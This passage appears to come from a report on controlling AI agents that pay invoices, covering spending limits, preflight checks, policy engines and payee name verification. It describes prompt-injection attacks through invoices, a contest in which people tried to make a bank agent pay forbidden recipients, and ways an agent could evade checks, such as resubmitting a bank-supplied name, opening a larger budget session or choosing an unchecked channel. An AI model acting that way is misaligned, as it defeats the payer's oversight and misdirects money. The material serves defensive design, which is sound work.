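Suppose the business has changed the recipient of the 12-unit payment. One way to enforce the rule is to cap the total that may go to alternative recipients, but the cap must be at least 12 to allow this change. A cap of 12 also lets an attacker send 12 units to the outdated original recipient and 4 units to each of three alternatives that the business did not choose, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the limit is instead one replacement, the attacker can misdirect only one of the smaller payments.

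| | 12 units | 4 units | 4 units | 4 units | Wrong total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen plan | Alternative | Original | Original | Original | 0 |
| Worst case, amount cap of 12 | Original | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative | 24 |
| Worst case, one replacement | Original | Alternative | Original | Original | 16 |

The remaining 16 is unavoidable because the payments in the last row also form an approved plan, the one that changes the recipient of the first 4-unit payment. If the business had chosen that plan, the service would have had to allow all four payments. The service receives the same requests in the attack and has no trustworthy information to tell the two cases apart, so any rule that blocks the attack would also block that plan.

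Zheng and colleagues prove this for batches of any size. Let payment i be worth aᵢ if it goes to the original recipient and bᵢ if it goes to the alternative, and let the payer allow any set of up to q replacements. Write R(M) for the largest total that an attacker can misdirect under a control M, whichever plan the business chose. Among all controls that let every approved plan finish on time, a limit of q replacements achieves the smallest possible R(M):

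`R(limit of q) = min R(M) = max (sum of aᵢ over I + sum of bⱼ over J)`

Here I and J are non-overlapping sets of at most q payments each. I contains the payments that wrongly go to the original recipient. This can happen only where the chosen plan made a replacement, so I has at most q members. J contains the wrong replacements, which the limit also caps at q. In the example, I is the 12-unit payment and J is one of the 4-unit payments, which gives 16.

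The theorem depends on a replay condition, under which an attacker can submit all the payments of any approved plan while another plan is the chosen one, with the same balances, deadlines and trusted information. The condition fails if the service receives a signed, current statement of the chosen plan in time, or if the payer can cancel the outdated payments before they settle. The service can then keep the worst-case wrong total below 16, and the total falls to zero if the service can verify every payment before its deadline. If the 12-unit payment can wait for verification and only the three smaller ones are urgent, the formula gives a worst case of 8.

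The advantage of a replacement limit over an amount cap depends on the sizes of the payments. If both recipients of each payment would get the same amount, the worst case under either control includes the q largest payments. An amount cap adds the largest combination of the remaining payments that fits under it, while a replacement limit adds only the next q largest. The two controls tie if all payments are equal, or if the payer allows changes to at least half of them. For four payments and one replacement, a replacement limit can reduce the worst case by at most one third, and the example reaches that maximum with its fall from 24 to 16.

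Zheng and colleagues measured smaller reductions on 356,613 amounts from IBM's simulated bank transactions and 1,980 from controlled payment scenarios. They grouped the amounts into batches and added their own recipients and permitted changes.

| Payments in batch | Replacements allowed | Reduction, IBM amounts | Reduction, scenario amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| 16 | 4 | 16.23% | 10.12% |
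| 64 | 16 | 16.88% | 12.52% |
| 32 | 1 | 2.62% | 0.95% |
| 64 | 1 | 1.32% | 0.58% |
| Any size | Half or more | 0% | 0% |

With one replacement in a large batch, the gain nearly disappears, probably because the second-largest payment is often close in size to the largest, which leaves an amount cap little room to improve the result. When Zheng and colleagues kept the scenarios' original payment sequences instead of regrouping the amounts, the reduction was 2.69%. They ran eight payments with two permitted replacements through MetaMask's delegation software on a local test blockchain. All 37 approved plans completed under both controls, and the worst wrong total fell by 13.74%, from 93,962 to 81,056 test units.

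These percentages describe the worst an attacker could do, not how often attacks happen, and nobody has measured how often real businesses revise batches in this way. But a counter adds little overhead, and it never did worse than the amount cap in these comparisons. Its main weakness is that an attacker can use up the single replacement first, which makes the legitimate change fail.

### When an instruction changes

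Suppose Alder approves EUR 4,860.00 for invoice 1047, and Birch then grants a EUR 200 credit for damaged goods. The agent still has authority to pay EUR 4,860.00, which Alder no longer owes, and if the approval was for an exact amount, it has none to pay the correct EUR 4,660.00. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning the use of agents, addresses part of this problem by requiring a new approval whenever the details change.

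Alder should also withdraw the old approval, and confirm that the withdrawal has taken effect, before it issues a new one. Otherwise the agent can use both. Zheng and colleagues cite a state audit of the City University of New York, which found that the university paid $544 twice because someone cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it. The university never got the money back.

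Reissuing a whole grant carries a similar risk. If the agent has spent EUR 20,000 of its EUR 25,000 monthly limit and Alder reissues the grant to add a supplier, resetting the spending total to zero would let the agent spend EUR 45,000 in one month. The total has to carry over to the new grant.

### When an employee leaves

The finance director who signed the agent's grant might leave on 10 December, three weeks before the grant expires. If the agent only had to present the signed grant, it could keep paying until 31 December. Blackburn and colleagues instead keep the grant as a permanent record of what the director allowed, and have software check at each payment whether it is still valid. The check may use a recent copy of the grant's status, so if Alder accepts copies up to an hour old, the agent could go on paying for up to an hour after Alder withdraws the authority.

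Alder still has to decide whether the grant should end. If it belonged to the director personally, it would end and suppliers may go unpaid until somebody renews it, whereas if it belonged to the office, a successor inherits an agent they may not know exists. A sensible compromise is to let the agent propose payments but not execute them until the successor confirms the grant. If nobody wants to keep the agent, South recommends deleting its identity from every connected system, because revoking only its current credentials can leave other permissions in place.

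A change in a person's circumstances can delay a payment without removing their authority to approve it. *Provable Compliance* describes a scenario in which the finance director's driving licence expires. The system may hold a large payment that requires a current identity document, but the director keeps their authority and can approve the payment once the document is renewed.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

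An agent that delegates part of a task to another agent may also need to delegate some authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) requires the scope of that authority to narrow at each step and does not let budget ceilings rise. However, an agent can still allocate the same money more than once. For example, an agent with EUR 1,000 left could give three others a ceiling of EUR 1,000 each, allowing them to spend EUR 3,000 in total. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, also permits this by design, because each credential has its own ceiling and other software has to track the total.

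The budgets an agent hands out must add up to no more than its own, and the agent must lose whatever it gives away. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, subtracts each allowance from the budget of the agent that grants it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with 1,000 could grant −500 and end up with 1,500. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, uses the Rust programming language to reject code that spends a budget after handing it over. Other code can still create a new budget without deducting it from an existing one.

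Even a correctly split budget can block a payment that the whole budget would cover. If four agents get EUR 250 each, none of them can pay a EUR 300 invoice alone, even if the other three have spent nothing. Revocation also becomes harder when agents can narrow credentials and hand them on without contacting the issuer. South found no clear, immediate way to pass a revocation down such a chain. The purchasing agent in Blackburn and colleagues' example is not allowed to pass on its authority at all. This is a good default for Alder, whose agent can still ask other agents to read invoices or compare prices without giving them any power to pay.

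## Checks made before a payment is sent

A limit on an agent's authority takes effect only when software checks payments against it. A preflight check does this before the payment leaves the firm, and it can allow the payment, deny it or refer it to a person. The check has to be independent of the agent, because otherwise whatever misleads the agent could also cause the check to approve a payment it should stop.

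### What makes a check independent

An independent check runs outside the agent, reads the actual payment call, uses reference data that the agent cannot edit, and controls the only route to the payment rail. All four conditions are necessary.

Alder could put the check inside the agent by telling it to compare every account number with the supplier file before paying. The agent would usually do so, but a hidden instruction in an invoice could lead it to skip the comparison. Agents can also misread a response as permission to spend, or repeat a payment after an unexpected retry, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The service therefore checks each payment against a budget in AWS's infrastructure before anything signs the payment.

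A check that runs outside the agent can still miss a wrong account if it reads only the agent's summary. The summary "Pay Birch EUR 4,860.00 for invoice 1047" matches Alder's records, but the call itself contains account 9026. Even a check that reads the call can miss an important part of it. Circle, the company that issues USDC, lets a payer list the blockchain programs that an agent's wallet may call. Some of those calls give another party, the spender, permission to withdraw tokens later. The list covers the program but not the spender, so the payer needs a separate rule on recipients to limit who the agent can give this permission to.

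If the agent can edit the data that payments are checked against, it can make any payment pass. In AWS's AgentCore payments service, a payer opens a session with a budget and an expiry time, and the agent pays within it. *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* warns developers not to let one role both open sessions and make payments. An agent with both powers could spend its $100 budget and then open a new session with a $10,000 budget. Circle protects its spending rules by emailing a one-time code to confirm each change. That works only if the agent cannot read the mailbox, and an agent that processes invoices may well have access to email.

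The last condition fails if a payment can take another route. Circle applies its rules only to requests sent through Circle, so a spender who already has permission to withdraw tokens can do so elsewhere without any check. Alder would have a similar gap if its agent's login also worked on the bank's website. *AI-GRACE* prevents this by giving the agent no credential that bypasses the check. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026), a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, goes further and puts the final check in the component that posts the payment to a ledger, because a payment cannot skip that component.

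### The check, step by step

This version of the check suits a firm that pays supplier invoices. Each word in capitals ends the check.

```
preflight(call):
    p = normalise(call)
    if p lacks an account, amount, currency or reference:   DENY

    debt = the debt in the intent record for p.reference
    if there is no such debt:                               REFER

    if invoice, order and goods received differ:            REFER
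    if p.account is not the payee's account on file:        REFER
    if p.amount or p.currency differs from the debt:        DENY
    if a payment for this debt is already sent or pending:  DENY
    if p breaks a limit in the grant or is too early:       DENY
    if no valid approval covers p:                          REFER
    ALLOW

at any step, if a record is unavailable:                    DENY, retry later
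```

Denial suits errors that can be resolved from the records, such as a wrong amount, since the agent can correct the payment and resubmit it. If the records are not enough to answer a question, such as who controls account 9026, it is better to refer the payment to a reviewer. A firm may prefer to run the remaining tests before it refers a payment, so that the reviewer sees all the problems at once.

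Normalising puts the call into a standard form, because software may treat 150, 150.0 and 150.00 as different values. Das recommends a fixed number of decimal places for each currency, such as two for euros and none for yen. Account numbers also need a standard form, since one invoice may print them with spaces and another without.

The check then finds the debt in Alder's intent record, which supplies the correct payee and amount for the later tests. This also helps prevent an agent from splitting a payment to get around its cap. An agent with a cap of EUR 5,000 per payment could try to send a stranger EUR 9,000 in two halves, but neither half would match a recorded debt.

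Three-way matching compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. It has to compare each line, because errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose Birch's invoice 1047 lists 100 lamps at EUR 30.00 and 93 brackets at EUR 20.00, for a total of EUR 4,860.00, but the warehouse received 98 lamps and 96 brackets. Those goods are also worth EUR 4,860.00, so comparing only the totals would miss that Birch billed for two lamps that never arrived.

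A match can also go out of date. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, includes a task with six supplier invoices in which a correction for rejected goods changes one receipt while the agent is working, so an invoice that matched before the correction no longer does. If Alder's warehouse rejected ten of the lamps, Alder would owe Birch EUR 4,560.00, but a match from the previous day would still support paying EUR 4,860.00. The check therefore has to read the receipt again just before payment.

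The duplicate search looks for earlier payments of the same debt. It should also look for payments with the same supplier and amount but a slightly different reference. It is better to refer these for review than to deny them, because a supplier may send identical bills every month. Payment requests also need an idempotency key, which lets the bank recognise a request that is repeated, such as when a message fails and is sent again.

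Under *AESP*, a payment needs to satisfy only one of the payer's policies, so loosening one policy can bypass a restriction in another. Suppose Alder lets its agent pay Birch up to EUR 5,000 at account 4417, and pay anyone up to EUR 50 for postage. A payment of EUR 4,860.00 to account 9026 satisfies neither policy and goes to a person. If somebody later raises the postage limit to EUR 5,000, the same payment passes despite the restriction on Birch's account. Partly for this reason, *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions.

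In the *Policy Engine* of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, the first wallet rule that matches a payment decides whether it is accepted, so a broad rule that accepts payments overrides any narrower rejection rule below it. The Open Agent Passport, a published specification for preflight checks, denies a payment if it breaks any rule in the relevant set. Adding a rule can therefore only make that set stricter, which is safer for a firm where several people edit the rules.

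The approval test compares the call with what a person approved. Requiring the exact approved amount would have stopped all 41 approval breaches that Rupawalla found at the simulated bank, while treating the approved amount as an upper limit would have stopped 36. Neither check would have corrected the payments to the three business partners unless the bank had already recorded the right split.

### When a record is unavailable

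If the supplier file is offline, the check cannot confirm whether account 9026 belongs to Birch. *AI-GRACE* blocks new payments when a required control or the record of past actions is missing. The Open Agent Passport also denies payments by default. An operator can choose to allow them, and the audit log records that choice.

Card payments leave less time for checks. Stripe, a payments company, issues cards for agents and can send each purchase to the payer's own software for approval. If the software does not respond within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the purchase based on the payer's settings (Stripe, *Issuing real-time authorizations*). Two seconds is too short to consult a person, so a purchase that needs human approval has to be declined first, and the agent can try again after someone approves it.

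Whether to deny all payments during an outage depends on how much harm a delay would do. Most invoices can wait an hour, so Alder loses little by denying everything. A travel agent's software might lose the last seat on a train, so it could allow small payments during an outage, say up to EUR 50 each and EUR 500 in total. The limit on the total matters because an attacker may be able to cause the outage, for instance by flooding the supplier file with requests, and then take whatever the fallback permits.

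### Invoice 1047 in the check

Alder's agent proposes to pay EUR 4,860.00 to account 9026. The call is complete, the intent record contains the debt, and the invoice matches the order and the goods received. The account test then fails, and the check refers the payment to a reviewer with both account numbers and the reason. The reviewer phones Birch on the number in the supplier file.

If Birch has changed banks, someone other than the agent updates the file and the payment goes through the whole check again. It needs the whole check because the tests for duplicates, limits and approval have not run yet, and the records already checked may have changed during the phone call. The table shows how the check treats this payment and other versions of it. Each except the last contains a single error.

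| Proposed payment | Test it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 4,860.00 to account 9026 | Payee's account | Refer |
| EUR 8,460.00 to Birch | Amount | Deny |
| A second EUR 4,860.00 to Birch | Duplicates | Deny |
| EUR 4,860.00 for goods that never arrived | Three-way match | Refer |
| EUR 4,860.00 on 31 October, a month early | Limits and due date | Deny |
| EUR 4,860.00 before the manager approves | Approval | Refer |
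| EUR 4,860.00 to account 4417 on 30 November, approved | None | Allow |

### Spending limits on payment platforms

The companies that supply agents with cards and wallets can do part of this check for payers. They mostly test amounts and destinations, and they don't hold the payer's purchase orders.

| Platform | Limits on amount | Limits on payee | Default | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS payment sessions | Total per session | None in the session | Budget is optional | A role that can also open sessions can escape the budget |
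| Stripe cards | Per purchase and per period | Merchant category and country | $500 a day if the payer sets no limit; $10,000 per purchase | Totals can lag, and later fees can exceed the limit |
| Circle wallets | Per payment, day, week and month | Lists of addresses | 100 USDC a month | Existing withdrawal permissions work outside Circle |
| Coinbase wallets | Value of each transaction | Lists of addresses | Rejects anything that no rule accepts | A broad rule can override a narrower one below it |

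AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a $100 spending limit that expires after an hour. This would cap how much an agent stuck in a loop could spend, but it would not stop an agent from paying the whole $100 to the wrong seller.

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* states that a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to count towards the spending total. An agent that spent $100 every five seconds might make about six more purchases, worth $600, after reaching its limit. Checking the limit and reserving the money in one indivisible step would prevent this. Merchants can also later add tips and fees that push spending over the limit. Daily limits reset at midnight UTC instead of covering any 24 consecutive hours.

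Stripe comes closest to a full check when the payer's own software answers the approval request. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows a request with the merchant's name, the amount, and notes that the payer attached to the card, such as an order number and the permitted merchant. The payer's software can look up the order and compare it with the request. Stripe also lets some customers have an agent create the cards. The agent might then write those notes too, and the comparison would depend on data the agent supplied.

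### A test of a policy engine

The most direct evidence on preflight checks comes from a contest run from March to August 2026 by APort, a company that makes authorisation software. It offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could get a simulated bank's agent to send money to a forbidden recipient. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 of their written attempts on 14 models from eight companies. In half of the test conditions, the model's payment calls went straight through, and in the other half, a policy engine following the Open Agent Passport checked each call first.

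The main results cover the three contest levels whose rules permitted some recipients and forbade others. An evaluation is one replay of one attempt on one model.

| | Model alone | With the policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Evaluations with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Evaluations with a forbidden transfer | 140 | 0 |
| Forbidden transfers in 68,970 matched evaluations | 105 | 0 |

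The engine reached its zero result while allowing 25,453 of the 25,640 payment calls it received. It denied the other 187, of which 148 named a forbidden recipient. The models made payment calls about equally often with and without the engine.

A count of zero still leaves room for a small failure rate. The 69,297 evaluations came from only 790 sessions, each by one contestant, and attempts from one session tend to resemble each other. Uchibeke therefore bases the upper bound on sessions. If a fraction p of sessions could defeat the engine, the chance that none of the 790 would do so is:

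`(1 − p)^790`

If the true rate were about 3/790 (0.38%, or one session in 263), a clean result would still occur about 5% of the time.

Without the engine, all 140 forbidden transfers came from 24 sessions, about 3% of the total. One session produced 67 of them, and ten produced 90%. A few contestants had found attacks that worked, and the replays multiplied the resulting transfers. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers even without it, so a payer using one of those models would have gained nothing from the engine in this test. The contestants were competing for a share of $6,500, and attackers with more at stake might have found more attacks that worked.

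The score of zero is less surprising because the engine blocks recipients who are not on a list, and the score counts payments to recipients who are not on that same list. As long as the agent had no other way to send money, only a software fault could have produced a failure. The test is good evidence that the software worked when given many strange requests, but it did not check whether a real firm would write the right list.

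The test also doesn't measure the rate of false refusals, because every request came from contestants rather than ordinary customers. Uchibeke, who designed, ran and analysed the test, founded APort, which has a commercial interest in the result. The data and scoring code are public, so others can recount the transfers.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports an earlier comparison from the same contest, in which 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy and none of 879 succeeded under a strict one. This evidence is weaker because the strict policy allowed no payments at all. Excluding network time, the hosted engine took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for an invoice. It checked each payment separately, without adding up a series of small ones. The specification includes referral to a person, but APort had not built that part.

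### A second language model as the checker

The check could use a language model instead of fixed rules. The model could handle questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether "mounting hardware" on an invoice means the brackets on the order. But it would also read text that an attacker may have written, which brings back the weakness the check is meant to remove.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a policy test must always give the same answer for the same input. Otherwise an auditor cannot confirm a past decision by rerunning it, and a rejected payment might pass on a second try. If a checker has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a payment each time, and its answers are independent, an agent that submits the payment ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it approved.

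Uchibeke's contest data show how much models can differ as checkers. Two models with no role in stopping payments read the records afterwards and tried to identify the transfers that the scoring software had counted. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of them, with three false alarms. Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4%, missing 3,356 transfers, with 139 false alarms. A payer who chose between them by reputation could easily have picked the worse one. These figures imply a pool of about 9,400 transfers, far more than the 140 in the main results, so they are weak evidence about the hardest cases.

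A sensible design lets the model make the rule-based check stricter but never looser. The model may refer an approved payment to a reviewer when an invoice looks odd, but it cannot overturn a denial. An attacker who misleads the model can then only obtain payments that the rules already allow, and the model's mistakes take up reviewers' time.

### Whether such checks make agent payments safe

The case for relying on preflight checks has five premises:

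1. Every payment goes through the check.
2. The check applies its rules correctly.
3. The rules allow only payments that the payer wants.
4. The records that the rules use are accurate.
5. People make the right decision on referred payments.

If all five premises hold, the firm sends no wrong payments. *APort Vault* supports the second premise, and the first held in the paper's simulated bank. A real payer has to establish the first by finding every credential that can move money. The other three depend on the payer's rules, records and staff.

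Rules can permit a harmful payment. Das points out that an agent allowed to pay approved vendors can still pick the wrong vendor or invoice total. In the contest, 99.4% of the payment requests at the three main levels named a permitted recipient, but Uchibeke notes that the person asking may still not have been entitled to the payment.

Tying each payment to a specific debt removes much of this problem. The agent can then pay the wrong supplier only if Alder also owes that supplier the same sum under the reference in the call. The remaining risk is mostly that the debt itself is fraudulent. For example, an employee could order goods from a friend's company and confirm a delivery that never happened, and every record would match. The usual defence is to have different people order, receive and approve goods, which an agent's check can enforce but not replace.

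Wrong records are harder to deal with, because a strict check will enforce them. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for tracing agents' mistakes to the material they work from, gives the example of a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent matched it to an approved purchase order and continued without a review by the procurement department. Company policy required one for invoices above $25,000, but the agent's written procedure still had an old, higher threshold. A preflight check built from the same procedure would have allowed the payment.

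In that example, the supplier's entry had a flag requiring procurement review, and the purchase order listed procurement approval as pending. A check that referred payments whenever two records disagreed would have caught the error without knowing the new threshold. To guard against false bank details, Alder can also refer the first payment after any change to the supplier file, even if everything matches. Otherwise, if a thief persuaded a clerk to enter account 9026, every later payment to that account would pass the check. A name check by the bank can also help because it uses a record outside Alder.

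False refusals cost money, and if they cost too much, a firm may loosen the rules or switch the check off. Suppose Alder paid 5,000 invoices a month and the check wrongly referred 2% of them to staff. Reviewing these 100 genuine invoices, at ten minutes each and EUR 40 an hour, would cost about EUR 670. If the agent would make five wrong payments a month without the check, each losing EUR 500 after recoveries, the check would have to stop two of them to cover its cost. Late fees and annoyed suppliers would raise the number it had to stop.

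Before committing to the check, Alder can run it for a month without blocking any payments, then count how many genuine invoices it would have held up and why. Many of the causes are likely to be minor, such as a one-cent rounding difference, which a small tolerance would fix.

Reviewers may tire when most referrals are false. In the same example, with 100 false referrals and five real errors, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time but miss every error. Das calls human review slow and says agents exist to skip the queue. He proposes letting software approve payments up to a ceiling and having people decide only the larger ones. This shortens the queue, but only the rules then check small payments, so their total needs a cap.

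It also helps to give the reviewer a specific task, such as "Ring Birch and ask about account 9026", because a reviewer can more easily click a button marked "approve" without checking anything. Neither of Uchibeke's tests included reviewers, so they don't show how well people do this work. Alder could find out by adding an invoice with a known error to the queue each week, with payment disabled, and counting how many its reviewers approve.

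## Confirming who owns the destination account

When the preflight check refers invoice 1047 to a reviewer, someone has to find out who owns account 9026. Alder owes money to a particular company, Birch Ltd. The payment order contains the name "Birch Ltd", which anyone can type, and an account number, which determines where the money goes. A payment can therefore carry the right name and still go to someone else. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, a report from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, describes fraud in which the thief keeps the name of a payee the payer knows but replaces the account number.

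### When the name and number disagree

In US states, section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wire transfers in which the name and account number identify different people. New York's version, *Misdescription of Beneficiary* (New York State Senate), lets the receiving bank rely on the number unless it knows about the mismatch, and the bank has no duty to look for one. According to LexisNexis (2019), even a careless bank is protected if it has no actual knowledge of the mismatch, because the rule is meant to promote automated processing.

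Suppose Alder were a New York firm and wired $4,860 to "Birch Ltd" at account 9026, which belongs to a thief. The receiving bank credits the account without noticing that the name doesn't match. If Alder proves that the thief was not entitled to the money, it does not have to pay for the transfer, unless its own bank proves that Alder knew beforehand that banks may pay by account number alone. A signed record stating that banks may do this is enough proof, so a firm that has signed one usually bears the loss. It can then try to recover the money from the thief.

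### What check digits can detect

An IBAN, or international bank account number, contains a country code, two check digits and the domestic account details. Suppose Birch's German IBAN is DE78 9001 0020 0012 3444 17. To test it, software moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, so DE becomes 1314. It then divides the result by 97, and the IBAN passes if the remainder is 1.

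The number is long, but the division can go in pieces, with each remainder placed in front of the next digits:

```
DE78 9001 0020 0012 3444 17  ->  900100200012344417131478

900100200 / 97    remainder 49
490123444 / 97    remainder 1
117131478 / 97    remainder 1     valid
```

If a clerk swaps the last two digits, the IBAN ends in 4471 and only the final step changes:

```
171131478 / 97    remainder 4     invalid
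```

The test catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits. About one in 97 random numbers will also pass.

The IBAN checksum doesn't show who owns the account. A thief's IBAN might be DE95 9001 0020 0056 7890 26, which leaves a remainder of 1, as any real account's IBAN does. An agent that reports "IBAN valid" has ruled out most typing errors but has not ruled out fraud.

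### Asking the bank that holds the account

The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the EU's Verification of Payee let the payer's bank ask the bank that holds account 9026 whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. The UK service began in 2020 with six banking groups, and more than 320 organisations now use it, according to *Confirmation of Payee* (2025) by Pay.UK, which runs the service. The EU's instant payments regulation has required banks and other payment providers in the euro area to offer the check since 9 October 2025. It gives some smaller kinds of provider a later deadline to offer instant payments themselves. Providers in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027 to introduce the check.

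The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) sets out the exchange between the two banks. At Alder it would go like this:

1. Alder enters the name "Birch Ltd" and the IBAN.
2. Alder's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares them with its own records and replies at once.
4. Alder's bank passes on any warning before Alder can authorise the transfer.
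5. Alder decides whether to pay.

Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results, and an agent should treat each one differently.

| Answer | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | Continue with the other checks |
| Close match | The name differs slightly, and the payer sees the name on the account | Refer it, unless a person has already accepted that name for this supplier |
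| No match | The name does not fit the account | Stop, so that a person can ring the supplier |
| Verification not possible | The banks could not complete the check | Continue only if the supplier has already confirmed this account |

If the bank reports a close match and gives the account name as "Birch Trading Ltd", an agent can copy that name into the order and repeat the check to complete its task. The second check will return a match because the agent has submitted the name the bank supplied. Software outside the agent should therefore take the name from the supplier file and keep the result of the first check.

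Banks also differ in what they count as a close match. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) lists punctuation, word order and the abbreviation for the type of company among minor differences. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* notes that there is no market-wide standard for comparing names, and that companies with several trading or branch names are a particular problem. The same supplier could therefore get a close match at one bank and no match at another.

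Under the EU regulation, providers must not let the check prevent a payer from authorising a transfer, so the payer can still send the payment when the check finds no match. A payer who continues past the warning accepts full responsibility, according to Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October*. The bank is not liable for a transfer to a wrong IBAN if it did the check properly, but it must refund the payer if the error happened because it did not.

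These rules assume that a person reads the warning. If Alder's agent operates the bank's website, the agent reads it and can click to continue. Alder should instead send the bank's answer to its preflight check and, if there is a mismatch, block the payment there until a person has dealt with it.

Some payments get no check. In the UK, the check normally happens when a customer adds or changes a payee, so an agent that pays a saved payee would not trigger it. The EU check covers ordinary and instant euro transfers between payment accounts, but PwC Legal lists loan accounts, fixed-term deposits and instant access savings accounts among the exceptions. A bank may also fail to provide the service. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Decision Notice* (2026) fined Bank of Ireland (UK) £3,779,300 for missing the UK deadline, after customers sent about £6.9 billion to more than 1.14 million new payees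 without the check. Most of that money presumably reached the right people.

The United States has a newer, more limited service. The Federal Reserve introduced a name check for banks in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification* explains that the check initially draws on 12 months of past transactions. A thief's newly opened account may have little history to compare, so this kind of check is probably weakest for the accounts that payers most need to verify.

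### Payments sent in files

Firms often send their bank many payments in one file, and the EU regulation lets business customers opt out of the check when they do. A firm that keeps the check may still find it hard to act on the results. *Verification of Payee*, from banking.vision, describes a process in which the bank holds the file, collects a result for every payment and returns them to the customer, who must then approve or refuse the whole file.

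In the first results from Luxembourg, 14% of payments returned no match. At that rate, a file of 20 payments would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one mismatch, assuming the answers were independent. A firm that refused every such file would hardly pay anyone, so it would soon get used to approving mismatches. Alder can avoid this by confirming its suppliers' accounts beforehand and leaving doubtful payments out of the file.

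Providers also handle the answers differently. Since June 2026, the payment company Convera has let close matches and payments it cannot verify go through automatically if they are in uploaded files, according to its *Verification of Payee (VoP)*. A payment from Alder to "Birch Trading Ltd" would then go through without anyone at Alder seeing the name. Hamburg Commercial Bank does not check a single-payment file that a business customer submits under the opt-out, according to its *Verification of Payee*. An agent that can choose its channel could therefore avoid the check, even unintentionally, by putting one payment in a file. The opt-out and the choice of channel should be settings that the agent cannot change.

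### What the first figures show

Early payee checks produced many false alarms. In Luxembourg, 60% of transfers returned a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, and 7% could not be verified, according to *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg’s financial sector* (2025) by ABBL, the country's bankers' association. ABBL published these figures less than two weeks after the checks began and says they largely depend on how accurately customers have recorded their payees.

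Fraud is much rarer than a no-match answer, affecting about one payment in 10,000 in Ireland, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). At Luxembourg's rate, 10,000 transfers would produce 1,400 no-match answers for perhaps one fraudulent payment. The comparison is rough because the Irish figure covers several kinds of payment, but a reviewer who sees 1,400 warnings for each fraud will stop reading them carefully.

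Alder can improve these odds by confirming the exact name on each supplier's account and recording it in its supplier file, which should eliminate most false alarms. If the no-match rate fell to 0.5%, the same 10,000 transfers would produce 50 warnings. A mismatch would also be a stronger sign of a problem, because the name had matched before and something must have changed.

Checks on new payees find more problems than checks on routine payments. Green and Abbott (2025), in *ScotPayments*, reported on 15,578 checks by eight users of the Scottish Government's payment service, mostly when they added or changed a payee. About 10% of the checks in 2025 returned no match, and in 12% of those cases the account did not exist. They estimate that about 5% of all checks should lead to a fraud enquiry, but do not report how many cases turned out to be fraud.

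Limited evidence suggests that name checks prevent misdirected payments. Pay.UK reports a 53% reduction in its rate of claims to recover payments sent in error, but it does not give the dates it compared, and other changes over five years may have contributed. One of the Scottish users had no returned payments between August and December 2024, after having some in the same months of 2023. In a Latvian survey from February 2026, 68% of people had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. People can easily misjudge this, since a warning about a misspelled name may make them think they had nearly paid the wrong account.

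It is too early to judge whether the EU check reduces fraud. The value of fraudulent payments in Ireland rose 27% in 2025, to EUR 179 million, but the check applied only for the last 12 weeks of the year. A fall in one type of fraud could also mean that thieves have switched to another, for example by using accounts in their own company's name.

### Changing a supplier's bank details

Most accounts-payable fraud of this kind begins with an email. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a business mailbox to request a payment or a change of bank details. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* cites findings by the Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for corporate finance staff, that business email compromise affected 74% of organisations in 2025 and that 76% experienced attempted or actual payments fraud. The second figure includes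 failed attempts, and neither measures how often firms lost money.

Eftsure, which sells payment verification, recommends independent confirmation for every new payee and every change of bank details, whether the request comes from a person, an invoice or an agent. The confirmation has to use a different channel from the request, such as the call to the number in the supplier file. Alder should ask a known contact to read out the new account number, because a busy contact may just say yes if Alder reads it out.

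The phone number needs the same protection as the account number. A thief could ask Alder to update Birch's contact details, wait a month, and then send new bank details. Alder's call to confirm them would go to the thief. Incoming calls are no safer. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup approved 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake.

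A waiting period gives the real supplier time to object. Alder could hold each change for five working days and notify all of Birch's existing contacts, including the old email address. If the request arrives on 10 November and the invoice is due on 30 November, the wait won't make the payment late. Thieves often press for immediate payment, so an urgent request is a good reason to keep the full wait.

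A limit on the first payment reduces the loss if the other steps fail. Alder might send EUR 500 of the EUR 4,860.00 to the new account, ring Birch to confirm that it arrived, and then release the other EUR 4,360.00. The limit must apply to the total sent to the new account until Birch confirms. Alder can't rely on an emailed receipt if the thief controls the mailbox.

Agents cannot be relied on to start this process. In Rupawalla's test at a simulated bank, only one of the four models arranged verification of the wire details in all eight attempts. Alder can take the choice away by removing the account field from the payment tool:

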